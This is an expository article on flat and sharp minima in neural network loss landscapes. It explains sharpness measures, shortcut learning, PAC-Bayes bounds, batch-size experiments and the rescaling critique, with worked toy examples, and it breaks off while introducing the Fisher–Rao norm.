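# Flat and sharp minima, and what they say about the features a neural network learns

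## One training task, many solutions

A flat minimum of a neural network is a setting of its internal numbers at which the network fits its training data well and still does when those numbers change slightly. At a sharp minimum the fit can be just as good, but a small change makes it much worse. Since the 1990s, researchers have asked whether this difference affects how a network performs on new data. More recently, they have asked whether it is also related to which properties of the data the network uses.

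### Weights, loss and training

A neural network is a function that takes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, and computes an output, such as scores for "cow" and "camel". The output depends on the network's weights, the adjustable numbers it uses to scale and combine the signals passing through it. Large networks have billions of weights.

Training uses examples with known answers. The loss measures how far the network's output is from the known answer, and the training loss is the average loss over all the training examples. The loss landscape is the training loss plotted against all the weights. Each setting of the weights is a point on the landscape, and the training loss is the height at that point.

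Training usually starts at a random place and goes downhill. The gradient lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and gradient descent repeatedly takes a small step against it:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets the size of the step. Computing the gradient over every example at every step is slow, so practitioners use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates it from a small random batch. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, give 32 to 512 examples as the usual batch size. Each batch gives a slightly different estimate, so the path downhill is noisy. Two runs that differ only in their random starting point or the order of their batches generally end at different weights.

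### More weights than examples

Both runs can still succeed because many different settings of the weights can fit the same training examples. A linear equation in two unknowns has a line of solutions. Similarly, each training example gives one equation that the weights must satisfy, and a network usually has far more weights than training examples.

*The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (Cooper, 2018) gives an exact version of this result for networks with smooth activation functions and a squared-error loss. The network has *n* weights and one output number per example, and it is trained on *d* examples, where *n* is larger than *d*. Fitting each example adds one equation, which removes one dimension from the space of weights. The settings with zero loss, if there are any, therefore form a smooth surface of *n* − *d* dimensions, though in rare cases the data must first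 be adjusted by a tiny amount. With a million weights and 50,000 examples, that surface has 950,000 dimensions. Cooper also showed that zero-loss settings exist when the last hidden layer is at least as wide as the number of examples, by constructing weights that fit every example.

Some of these solutions are the same function written with different weights. Others give the same outputs on the training examples but different outputs elsewhere. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. They found underspecification in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and the analysis of health records. Changing only the random seed could produce networks that scored alike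 on the usual test but behaved differently on tests designed to probe them.

### The animal and the background

Suppose every cow in a collection of photographs stands on grass and every camel stands on sand. A classifier could tell the cows from the camels by the animal itself or by the ground. Either could be a feature, which is a property of the input that the network computes and uses to produce its output.

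A model with two weights is enough to show the problem. Let *a* be 1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and let *b* be 1 for grass and −1 for sand. The model outputs *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b*, and the right answer is *a*. In the training photographs *a* and *b* are always equal, so the squared error on each is (*w*₁ + *w*₂ − 1)². The error is zero for any two weights that add up to 1.

| Weights (*w*₁, *w*₂) | Feature in use | Output, cow on grass | Output, cow on a beach |
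|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | animal | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | background | 1 | −1 |
| (½, ½) | both | 1 | 0 |

More photographs of cows in meadows would not distinguish these solutions, no matter how many we collected. A single photograph of a cow on a beach would, because the first model still labels it "cow", the second labels it "camel", and the third gives neither label.

The background here is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the situations that matter later. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar example with pictures of stars and moons, where shape, size and position all predicted the label during training. A standard network learned to use position, so its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved to new positions.

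Real image classifiers have the same problem with animals. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, showed that a commercial image tagger recognised a cow in a pasture but missed one on a beach. They also trained a classifier on pictures from automatic wildlife cameras. It mislabelled 19% of animal pictures taken on other days by the same cameras, and 41% of those taken by new cameras in the same region. Cropping the pictures to the animal reduced the error rates to 8% and 20%, so the rate still more than doubled at new sites. The scenery is probably not the only cause, since lighting and viewpoint also change between sites.

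The Waterbirds benchmark, made by pasting birds onto pictures of land or water, gives tighter control. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, trained a network on the 4,555 images in which each bird has its usual background. On a test set with mixed backgrounds, it got 68.4% right overall and 33.4% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. The same kind of network, trained on copies of the images with the backgrounds shuffled, reached 95.1% overall and about 92% on the worst combination. The architecture could therefore learn to use the bird, but in the original training images the background predicted the label equally well.

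Large-scale pretraining does not remove the problem. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) fitted a simple classifier to the outputs of CLIP and SigLIP 2, two widely used models trained on images paired with text. They trained the classifier only on birds against their usual backgrounds. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 24.5% with CLIP and 21.9% with SigLIP 2, well below the 50% expected from random guessing.

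### Two kinds of test, two kinds of score

In-distribution test data come from the same source as the training data, so the cows are new but still on grass. Out-of-distribution test data come from a different source, such as photos of cows on beaches. The training loss counts only in-distribution errors, so it does not determine out-of-distribution performance, as *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) points out. A network can therefore have excellent in-distribution accuracy and poor out-of-distribution accuracy even if the training procedure has no fault.

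Test error is the share of test examples that a network gets wrong. The generalisation gap compares test performance with training performance. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, define it as test loss minus training loss, and one can take the same difference between errors. The two scores can rank networks in opposite orders. A network with no training errors and 5% test error has a gap of 5 points; one with 8% training error and 10% test error has a gap of only 2 points and makes twice as many mistakes on the test. When every network in a comparison fits its training data almost perfectly, the distinction hardly matters. (Keskar and colleagues use "generalization gap" for something else, the drop in test accuracy when training moves from small batches to large ones.)

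### Measuring the shape of a minimum

A minimum is a setting of the weights from which no small change lowers the training loss. Researchers also use the word loosely for any end point of training with very low loss. This loose use is hard to avoid because cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, can keep falling towards zero without reaching it. A basin is a connected region of low loss around a minimum.

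With one weight, the second derivative of the loss measures how sharply the ground curves. Compare two parabolas with their lowest point at *w* = 0:

- wide: loss = ½*w*², with second derivative 1
- narrow: loss = 50*w*², with second derivative 100

Both parabolas have zero loss at the bottom. Moving the weight by 0.1 from there raises the loss to 0.005 on the wide parabola and to 0.5 on the narrow one. If we define the basin as the range where the loss stays below 0.5, the wide basin runs from −1 to 1 and the narrow one from −0.1 to 0.1. The basins differ in width by a factor of 10, while the parabolas differ in curvature by a factor of 100.

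The basin volume is the size, in weight space, of the region around a minimum where the loss stays below a chosen threshold. With many weights, small differences in the basin's width make large differences in its volume. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, note that doubling the width along each of *N* weights multiplies the volume by 2 to the power *N*, which is about 10³⁰ for just 100 weights.

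With many weights, a table of second derivatives takes the place of the single number. This table is the Hessian, and it has one entry for every pair of weights. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a special set of perpendicular directions. If one weight follows the wide parabola and another the narrow one, the eigenvalues are 1 and 100. Two summaries of them are in common use:

- The top eigenvalue, here 100, is the curvature in the steepest direction. At a minimum, the worst step of a small length *r* raises the loss by about ½*r*² times this number.
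- The trace, here 101, is the sum of all the eigenvalues. Adding independent random noise of typical size *s* to every weight raises the loss, on average, by about ½*s*² times this number.

The top eigenvalue and the trace can rank two minima differently. A minimum with curvatures 60 and 60 has a lower top eigenvalue than the one just described (60 against 100) but a higher trace (120 against 101), so it is flatter by the first measure and sharper by the second. Researchers have not settled on one measure. *Flatness After All?* (2025) calls the trace the leading measure in current work, while *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) argues that lowering the top eigenvalue matters more for performance on new data.

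In the cow-and-camel model, the Hessian has eigenvalues 4 and 0. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction along the line of solutions, where trading one feature for the other doesn't change the loss. Cooper found more generally that the Hessian at a zero-loss solution typically has *d* positive eigenvalues and *n* − *d* zeros. So even a sharp minimum is level in most directions, and its sharpness depends on the size of the positive curvatures.

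In this small model the eigenvalues are also the same at every solution, so we cannot tell from the curvature whether the model uses the animal or the ground. Deep networks multiply the weights of different layers together, so their curvature can change from one solution to another. Researchers disagree about whether those changes correspond to changes in the features the network uses.

Researchers also began to train networks to avoid sharp minima. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Foret, Kleiner and colleagues, 2020) introduced sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which takes each gradient at a nearby point of higher loss to try to reach minima whose whole neighbourhood has low loss.

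### What the dispute is about

The oldest view is that flat minima generalise better, meaning they do better on new data. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) gives the intuition that new data shift the loss landscape slightly, and a slight shift raises the loss only a little where the landscape is flat. Critics object that the same function can sit at a flat or a sharp point depending on how its weights are written, so raw flatness cannot be what determines how well it generalises.

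Another view is that the shape of a minimum reflects the features inside the network, and that a sharp minimum may belong to a function that draws finer distinctions. Some researchers hold that networks at flat minima use simple features. If so, such a network might identify cows by the grass around them, since grass is easier to detect than a cow's anatomy. Others look at which basin a network is in rather than how wide the minimum is, because networks in separate basins may rely on different features.

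Researchers still disagree about which of these views is right. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) measures curvature in language models of up to 7 billion weights and describes the evidence on flatness and generalisation as mixed. The views differ on four points.

1. Does training seek out flat minima? The noise in SGD might push a network out of narrow basins, or wide basins might just be easier to hit because they take up more room.
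2. Does flatness predict accuracy on in-distribution data? Andriushchenko and colleagues separate a strong claim, that sharpness and test performance go together across networks, from a weak one, that the flattest networks do well while some sharp ones may do well too.
3. Does sharpness-aware training improve features by flattening? Networks trained with SAM often score higher on tests, but the method might change what they learn by some other route.
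4. Does flatness explain behaviour on out-of-distribution data? Intuition suggests that a flat minimum should survive a change of scenery. In several of the comparisons that Andriushchenko and colleagues ran, the sharper networks made fewer errors on such data.

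## The view that flat minima generalise better

In *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* (1994), Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a training method that looks for flat minima. They set out the theory at length in *Flat Minima* (1997). They argued that a flat minimum takes less information to describe than a sharp one, and that networks with short descriptions do better on new data. Other researchers have since reached the same conclusion in different ways. Keskar and colleagues made the idea popular almost twenty years later with experiments that compared training with small and large batches.

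### Fewer bits to describe the weights

The argument starts from the minimum description length principle, which Hinton and van Camp had applied to networks in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993). The principle says that the best model of some data is the one that minimises the length of the model's description plus the length of the description of its errors. A more complex model can always fit the training data better, but part of the improvement may come from fitting noise. If two models fit equally well, the one with the shorter description had less capacity to memorise noise.

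A flat minimum has a short description because its weights need few digits. Suppose a weight lies somewhere between −1 and 1, and the network works equally well anywhere in an interval of width 0.2 around it. To describe the weight, cut the range in half, write 1 or 0 for the half that contains the weight, and repeat until the remaining interval is narrow enough. Each cut costs one bit, so approximately

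bits per weight = log₂(range ÷ tolerated interval)

Here the range is 2 and the tolerated interval is 0.2, so the weight needs log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. If it tolerates an interval of only 0.002, it needs log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. A network with 1,000 such weights needs about 3,300 bits at the flat minimum and about 10,000 at the sharp one. The total is lowest where the box of tolerated weights has the largest volume, which connects this argument to basin volume.

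Hochreiter and Schmidhuber defined a flat minimum slightly more strictly than most later researchers. Throughout the flat region, the training error must stay tolerable and the network must compute almost the same function. Their method, flat minimum search, adds a penalty to the training error. The penalty estimates the number of bits needed to describe the weights, based on how strongly the outputs respond to each weight.

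They first tried flat minimum search on a problem with a known best solution. The task was to classify points in a plane by whether their horizontal coordinate was above zero. Noise in the data made an error rate of 9.27% unavoidable. They trained ten networks the ordinary way and ten with flat minimum search, all on the same 200 points. On 120,000 test points, the average error rate was 1.2 percentage points above the unavoidable rate for the ordinary networks and less than 0.1 points above it for the others. Ordinary training kept adjusting the weights to fit outliers. Flat minimum search switched off all but one of the hidden units and cut the connection to the vertical coordinate, which was irrelevant to the task.

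They also predicted movements of the German stock index, scoring each method by the changes it predicted correctly minus those it predicted wrongly, as a percentage of all movement. Flat minimum search had the best average in all three versions of the task. Its lead over weight decay, a standard method that shrinks weights, was negligible with quarterly data (43.6 against 43.5) but larger with weekly data (21.3 against 13.0). The networks had only eight or nine hidden units, and the method prunes them as it flattens them, so the results can't show whether the improvement came from flatness or from the smaller network.

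The argument assumes that target functions in the real world tend to be ones that a network can express with imprecise weights. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber acknowledged that if every possible target function were equally likely, no method could be expected to beat one that simply reduces training error. They also assumed that the noise in the data averages to zero and that small errors are more common than large ones. The number of bits needed to describe a weight depends on the width of the tolerated interval relative to the weight's range, so a width of 0.2 means little unless the range is specified.

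This view bears on features indirectly. A short description uses no bits on an input that doesn't help, which is why the vertical coordinate disappeared. But the background in the cow photographs helps on the training data, so counting bits would favour the animal or the background depending on which is easier to compute, and that may be the background.

### A guarantee for noisy weights

PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") turns a similar idea into a bound on test error. Before seeing the training data, one chooses a probability distribution over the weights, called the prior. After training, one adds random noise to the trained weights, and the resulting distribution is the posterior. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior. In a simple form that Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization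 Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, build on, the bound is

test error ≤ training error + √[(KL + ln(*m*/δ)) / (2(*m* − 1))]

Both errors are averages over the noisy copies of the network, and *m* is the number of training examples. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the random choice of those examples.

Suppose the prior is centred on zero and both distributions have noise of the same typical size σ in every weight. Then

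KL = ‖*w*‖² / (2σ²)

where ‖*w*‖, the norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Take two minima with norm 10. At the flat one, noise of size 0.1 barely raises the training error, so KL can be 100 ÷ 0.02 = 5,000. At the sharp one that much noise would ruin the fit. Reducing it to 0.01 saves the fit but raises KL to 500,000. With 50,000 examples, the square-root term is about 0.22 for the flat minimum and 2.2 for the sharp one. An error rate can never exceed 1, so only the flat minimum gets a useful bound: at most 22 percentage points above its training error.

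Dziugaite and Roy got bounds of about this size for real networks. They trained a network with 471,000 weights on 55,000 handwritten digits to tell 0–4 from 5–9. Then they searched for the broadest noise that did not spoil the fit, choosing a separate size for each weight. They centred the prior on the network's random starting weights, which training had not yet influenced. The KL divergence was 5,144, and a tighter form of the theorem bounded the noisy network's error at 16.1%. Its measured test error was about 3.4%, so the bound is loose, but bounds based on counting weights are useless for a network this size. When they trained the same kind of network on random labels, the KL divergence was 201,131 and the bound was above 100%, as it should be, since the network had memorised its labels and did no better than chance on new ones.

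This is probably the best theoretical support for the view, but it has limits. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) points out that such bounds cover the average error of networks with perturbed weights. The original network, which is the one people use, needs a separate argument. A poor bound is also not evidence of poor performance. The sharp minimum in the example might generalise well even though the theorem fails to prove it.

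Flatness is also only half of what the bound depends on. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, rewrote it with sharpness as a separate term:

test loss with noise ≤ training loss + expected sharpness + 4√[(‖*w*‖²/(2σ²) + ln(2*m*/δ)) / *m*]

Expected sharpness is the average rise in training loss when the noise hits the weights. More noise increases it and shrinks the last term, so a guarantee needs low sharpness and a small norm together. (This version has a looser constant. A KL divergence of 5,000 with 50,000 examples now adds about 1.3, which is useless as a guarantee, and Neyshabur and colleagues used the two quantities to compare networks instead.)

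In one experiment, researchers trained networks on 10,000 correctly labelled images plus a varying number of randomly labelled ones. Every network fitted the 10,000 images, but test error rose with the number of random labels. Sharpness alone tracked this rise poorly, but at equal expected sharpness, the networks with higher test error had larger norms. Cheng and colleagues report that measures combining sharpness and norms did less well in a later evaluation of over 10,000 networks, with rank correlations with generalisation of 0.40 or below.

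The bound contains no term for features. In the cow-and-camel model, every solution has the same training error and the same curvature, so noise increases the error of each by the same amount. Relying on the animal, (1, 0), and relying on the background, (0, 1), also have the same norm, so they have the same bound. The mixed solution (½, ½) has half the squared norm and therefore a better bound, even though it gives no answer for a cow on a beach. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only in-distribution data.

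### Room around the decision boundary

A classifier divides the space of inputs into regions, one for each label, and its margin is the distance from the training examples to the nearest boundary between regions. The support vector machine, an older, simpler classifier, chooses the straight boundary with the widest margin so that new examples near the training examples fall on the correct side.

Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, argue that flatness plays the role of a wide margin in a neural network. Changing the weights slightly shifts the decision boundary. At a flat minimum, the network still gives the training examples the same labels after this shift, so the boundary must be a safe distance from them. At a sharp minimum, some examples are so close to the boundary that a small shift puts them on the wrong side.

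The researchers needed to compare ordinary minima with ones that fit the training data but generalise badly. Ordinary training rarely finds the second kind, so they "poisoned" the loss by adding a term that rewards wrong answers on a separate set of examples. On a toy problem with two interleaved spirals of points, the ordinary network's boundary stayed far from the data points. The poisoned network's boundary wound between the points, leaving many of them in small isolated regions or at the tips of narrow ones, and its minimum was much sharper. On photographs of house numbers, an ordinary and a poisoned network with the same architecture and starting weights both reached 100% accuracy on the training data. On test data the ordinary network reached 97.1% and the poisoned one 28.2%, and the poisoned minimum was again much sharper.

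This striking contrast is between a normally trained network and a poisoned one. It shows that a decision boundary contorted enough to misclassify most test images is also fragile, but two normally trained networks might differ in sharpness for other reasons. Fan and colleagues reproduced the poisoning result on other image data, but they also found that training on more data can produce sharp minima that generalise better than flat ones.

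The link between margin and flatness is clearer in a model simple enough to solve mathematically. In *Unveiling the structure of wide flat minima in neural networks*, Baldassi, Lauditi and colleagues (2021) studied a one-layer network in which every weight is either 1 or −1. Its margin is how far the output stays from the decision threshold on the worst training example. Typical solutions with zero margin are isolated, so reaching another solution requires flipping a sizeable share of the weights. Typical solutions with a positive margin are much rarer, but each has an enormous number of other solutions close by, and these neighbourhoods merge into wide flat regions. Because the training labels are random, the calculation connects flatness to margin but doesn't show whether either improves accuracy on new data.

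The argument is weakest where it goes from flatness, which concerns changes in the weights, to generalisation, which concerns changes in the input. The two kinds of change are nearly interchangeable in a one-layer network, because the output depends only on products of weights and inputs. But Baldassi and colleagues note that in a deep network there is no straightforward way even to define a margin for the hidden layers.

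This argument comes closest to being about features, because the width of the margin depends on which features the network uses. But a wide margin is not evidence that a feature is good. In photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand, the backgrounds differ in colour across most of the image, while the animals differ in a few details of shape. A network that separates the photographs by background colour could easily have a wider margin than one that separates them by the animals' shape.

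### A slightly shifted landscape

The most familiar argument is the intuition, mentioned earlier, that new data shift the loss landscape slightly and that this shift raises the loss less at a flat minimum than at a sharp one. Some shift is expected because the training and test losses come from different samples of the same kind of data.

*ZENITH* (2026), which proposes a new optimiser, gives the picture as a formula. If the test landscape is a copy of the training landscape with its minimum moved a short way, then approximately

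test loss − training loss ≤ ½ × top eigenvalue × (size of shift)²

This is the earlier estimate for the worst small step away from a minimum, with the shift as the step.

He, Huang and Yuan (2019), in *Asymmetric Valleys*, checked whether such shifts occur. They moved the weights of a 110-layer image classifier along a chosen direction and plotted the training and test losses. The largest gap between the two curves was 0.223, and sliding the test curve sideways by 0.4 reduced it to 0.0335. They saw similar matches with other directions, networks and data sets. These results give the picture some support. Before comparing the curves, however, they removed any difference in height between the curves' lowest points. This does not affect comparisons of positions within one valley, which was their purpose. But that height difference could be larger at one minimum than at another, and a sideways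 shift would not explain why.

They also found "sharp" and "flat" too simple as descriptions, because every minimum they examined had directions in which the loss rose steeply on one side and gently on the other. They proved that, under a random shift, a point somewhat towards the gentle side has lower expected test loss than the exact minimum. By this account, a network's position within a valley can matter as much as which valley it is in.

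The formula also depends on the shift being equally large at flat and sharp minima, and there is no general reason to expect that. Take the wide and narrow parabolas from before, with curvatures 1 and 100, and suppose the new data instead tilt both by the same small slope, 0.1. The lowest point of the wide parabola moves by 0.1, while that of the narrow one moves by only 0.001 because its walls are steeper. The loss at the trained weight is then 0.005 above the new minimum on the wide parabola and 0.00005 above it on the narrow one, so the sharp minimum does better when the tilt is the same.

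The picture doesn't involve features, and it fails for the kind of change that exposes a shortcut. In the cow-and-camel model, the training loss is (*w*₁ + *w*₂ − 1)². If every cow moves to the beach and every camel to a meadow, the loss becomes (*w*₁ − *w*₂ − 1)². The valley keeps its curvature but turns by 90 degrees, so the direction that was level in training, where one feature replaces the other, is now the steep one. Relying only on the animal still gives zero loss, but relying only on the background now gives a loss of 4.

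### Small and large batches

Keskar and colleagues revived interest in the idea with an experiment on a practical problem. Large batches make it easier to spread training over many processors, but practitioners had noticed that networks trained with them did worse on test data.

They trained six networks on handwritten digits, speech sounds and small photographs. They trained each network with batches of 256 examples and with batches containing 10% of the training data (5,000 images for the photographs). They repeated each run from five random starting points and continued until the loss stopped improving. To measure sharpness, they searched for the combination of weight changes that raised the training loss most, allowing each weight *w* to change by up to 0.001 × (|*w*| + 1). A score of 100 means the loss rose by about 1.

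| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, speech | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, photographs in 10 classes | 80.0% | 77.3% | 28.6 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, photographs in 10 classes | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
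| Shallow convolutional, photographs in 100 classes | 49.6% | 46.5% | 29.9 | 259 |
| Deep convolutional, photographs in 100 classes | 63.1% | 57.8% | 12.8 | 422 |

Training accuracy was above 98% in every case. All six networks did worse on test data when trained with large batches, and they ended at minima that were from 9 to more than 200 times sharper. Even these minima were steep in only about 5% of directions.

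In a further test, Keskar and colleagues trained with small batches, saved the network after each pass through the data, and continued training each saved copy with large batches. Copies from the first few passes still ended at sharp minima with poor accuracy, while later copies ended at flatter minima with better accuracy. They concluded that by the later passes, the noise of small batches had moved the network to a flat region, from which large batches could complete the training.

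The experiment established that sharpness and test accuracy moved together when batch size changed. It is weaker evidence that sharpness caused the loss of accuracy. The size of the effect doesn't match well across networks: on the digits, sharpness rose by a factor of 167 and accuracy fell by 0.2 points, while on the photographs in 100 classes the deep network's sharpness rose by a factor of 33 and its accuracy fell by 5.3 points. (The digits are an easy task, which leaves less room for a fall.)

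Their own attempt at a remedy raises a bigger doubt about whether sharpness harms accuracy. They trained the four photograph networks on randomly flipped, rotated and shifted copies of the images. Large batches then came within 1.5 points of the accuracy of small ones on two networks and overtook them on the other two. The large-batch minima became less sharp but still scored between 104 and 469, far above the small-batch scores in the table. They took this as a sign that the networks were still too sensitive. One could equally conclude that a network can be sharp, by this measure, and lose little or no accuracy.

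Later work also changed the explanation for the accuracy gap. Larger batches mean fewer updates in each pass through the data. With 50,000 images, batches of 5,000 give 10 updates per pass, while batches of 256 give almost 200. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) examined whether changing the length of training could close the gap. According to the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), researchers traced the gap to the small number of updates and could eliminate it by adjusting that number. Others started with a lower learning rate, then raised it in proportion to the batch size, and lost no accuracy with batches of up to 8,192 images on ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million photographs.

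## The view that flatness depends on how the weights are written

The arguments for flat minima rely on flatness measured in the space of weights, but a network's accuracy depends only on the function it computes. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that minima of very different sharpness can compute the same function. Researchers have since tried to define flatness so that it doesn't depend on how the weights are written.

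### One function, many values of sharpness

Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which keep positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive factor multiplies its output by the same factor. In a network with two layers of weights, one can therefore multiply the first layer by a positive factor α and divide the second by α without changing the output for any input, or the accuracy on any data.

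The smallest example has one weight in each layer. The output is *w*₁*w*₂, the target is 1, and the loss is ½(*w*₁*w*₂ − 1)². The loss is zero wherever *w*₁*w*₂ = 1, which includes the points (1, 1) and (100, 0.01). At these points, the Hessian has *w*₂² and *w*₁² on its diagonal and 1 off the diagonal, so its eigenvalues are 0 and *w*₁² + *w*₂². The largest curvature is 2 at (1, 1) and about 10,000 at (100, 0.01).

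Dinh and colleagues proved that the same thing happens in any ReLU network with a hidden layer. If the Hessian at a minimum is not zero, rescaling the weights can produce an equivalent minimum where the Hessian's top eigenvalue is arbitrarily large, and the trace grows with it.

Counting the steep directions doesn't solve the problem either. In a deeper network, each layer can be rescaled by its own factor, as long as the factors multiply to 1. This can make almost all the positive eigenvalues large at once. The number of exceptions is at most the number of weights in the smallest layer, so if there are 50,000 positive eigenvalues and that layer has 1,000 weights, at least 49,000 of the eigenvalues can grow without limit.

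The measure that Keskar and colleagues used partly compensates for this by letting each weight *w* change by up to 0.001 × (|*w*| + 1). In the two-weight network, the worst allowed change raises the loss by about 0.000008 at (1, 1) and about 0.005 at (100, 0.01), so the second point still looks 650 times sharper. The "+ 1" causes this by letting the tiny weight change by 10% of its value. Keskar and colleagues also used a version that searches only in randomly chosen directions, and Dinh and colleagues could not construct a similar failure for that version.

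Basin volume fails differently, because it is infinite at every minimum. In the two-weight network, the loss stays below 0.005 while *w*₁*w*₂ is between 0.9 and 1.1. These weights form a strip that gets thinner as *w*₁ grows but never ends. The part between *w*₁ = 1 and *w*₁ = 2 has an area of about 0.14, and each further doubling of *w*₁ adds the same area. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's bit-counting argument avoids infinite volumes only because they limit the range of each weight.

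### Changing the coordinates

The second half of the paper rewrites the weights in new coordinates instead of moving to another point on the same landscape. For example, substituting *w* = *v*/10 into the narrow parabola from earlier, with loss 50*w*², gives ½*v*², which is the wide parabola, though the model makes the same predictions. A substitution that stretches some regions more than others can also reverse which of two minima is flatter.

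Practitioners use substitutions like this, such as weight normalisation, which stores a group of weights as a length and a separate vector *v* that gives only their direction. The length of *v* therefore has no effect on the output, but making *v* ten times longer divides the curvature with respect to *v* by 100. Every minimum thus has equivalents that are arbitrarily flat or sharp with respect to *v*.

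Dinh and colleagues pointed out that measuring how fast the output changes with the input, rather than with the weights, has a similar problem, because the result depends on the units of the input. For example, dividing every pixel value by 255 before training changes the slope with respect to the pixels.

They traced the problem to the arguments connecting flatness to the KL divergence. The KL divergence between two distributions over the weights stays the same if one rewrites both in new coordinates, but flatness does not. The formula KL = ‖*w*‖²/(2σ²) assumes the same amount of noise in every weight, which ties it to particular coordinates.

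Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, note that rescaling affects PAC-Bayes bounds less than it affects sharpness alone, because rescaling that lowers the sharpness often raises the norm. In the two-weight network, though, the squared norm equals the top curvature, so moving from (1, 1) to (100, 0.01) increases both. The bound still holds at the second point, but it gives a much weaker guarantee for the same function.

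### How much of the original view survives

A common reply is that the rescaling argument shows only that good minima can be sharp. It doesn't show that flat minima can be bad. In the two-weight network, *w*₁² + *w*₂² is never below 2 when *w*₁*w*₂ = 1, so (1, 1) is already the flattest version of the function. Rescaling a larger ReLU network also lowers the curvature in one layer only by raising it in another, so there is a limit to how flat it can make a function. (Later work on sharpness-aware training did find flat minima that generalise badly, by a different construction.)

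This reply is right about plain rescaling, but it doesn't make comparisons of raw sharpness reliable. If a network generalises badly and its minimum is sharp, the sharpness might come from the function, or the layers might just be out of balance, in which case an equally bad network exists at a flatter point. The reply is also weaker for networks with weight normalisation, where changing the length of *v* can flatten a minimum as easily as sharpen it.

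Another reply is that training would rarely reach a point like (100, 0.01). When gradient descent takes very small steps on the two-weight network, *w*₁² and *w*₂² change at the same rate, so the difference between them stays constant. To end at (100, 0.01), a run would have to start with a difference of about 10,000, but practitioners usually start with weights of similar size. Larger steps make this outcome even less likely, because gradient descent is unstable at a minimum whose top curvature exceeds 2 divided by the learning rate. For a learning rate of 0.01, that limit is 200.

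This probably rules out the extreme cases. Milder imbalances could still distort a comparison between networks trained with different settings.

The same calculation shows when raw sharpness is the right measure. Whether a step overshoots depends on the weights as the optimiser stores them, so dependence on coordinates is not a problem when studying training itself. The curvature measure that Kalra and colleagues built for language models serves this purpose and needs fewer than ten forward passes, each of which runs the network once on a batch of data.

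### Measures unaffected by rescaling

*ASAM* (2021) introduced adaptive sharpness, which limits the change to each weight in proportion to the weight's size. If δ is the change to the weights, the measure is

adaptive sharpness = the largest value of loss(*w* + δ) − loss(*w*), over all δ with √(Σ(δᵢ/*w*ᵢ)²) ≤ ρ

Multiplying a weight by 100 also multiplies its allowed change by 100, so the two cancel. At a minimum and for small ρ, Andriushchenko and colleagues show that this is about ½ρ² times the top eigenvalue of an adjusted Hessian, whose entries are

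|*w*ᵢ| × *H*ᵢⱼ × |*w*ⱼ|

In the two-weight network at (100, 0.01), the diagonal entries are 100² × 0.01² = 1 and 0.01² × 100² = 1, and the off-diagonal entries are both 100 × 0.01 × 1 = 1. All four entries are also 1 at (1, 1), so the top eigenvalue is 2 at both points.

Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2021), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, proposed a measure for a single layer. Each row *w*ₛ of the layer's weight matrix holds the weights that feed one unit. Relative flatness is

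κ = Σ over all pairs of rows *s*, *t* of (*w*ₛ · *w*ₜ) × trace(*H*ₛₜ)

where *H*ₛₜ is the block of the Hessian for the weights in rows *s* and *t*. Despite its name, a high value means a sharp minimum. For the second layer of the two-weight network there is only one row, and κ = *w*₂² × *w*₁² = 1 at both points.

This definition comes from an argument about features. The chosen layer multiplies a feature vector φ by its weight matrix *W*. Changing the weights from *W* to *W* + *WA*, for some matrix *A*, has the same effect on the output as changing the features from φ to φ + *A*φ. A network that tolerates changes proportional to its weights therefore also tolerates small changes in its features.

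Petzka and colleagues showed that κ approximately determines the generalisation gap under two main conditions. The training examples must represent the data well in feature space, and nearby points in feature space must have the same label. The second condition matters because a flat network keeps giving the same answer when the features change slightly, which is no advantage if the correct label has changed.

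Liang, Poggio and colleagues proposed the Fisher–Rao norm in 2019. It uses the Fisher matrix *F*, which describes how strongly the network's predictions respond to each pair of weights:

squared Fisher–Rao norm = *w*ᵀ*Fw*

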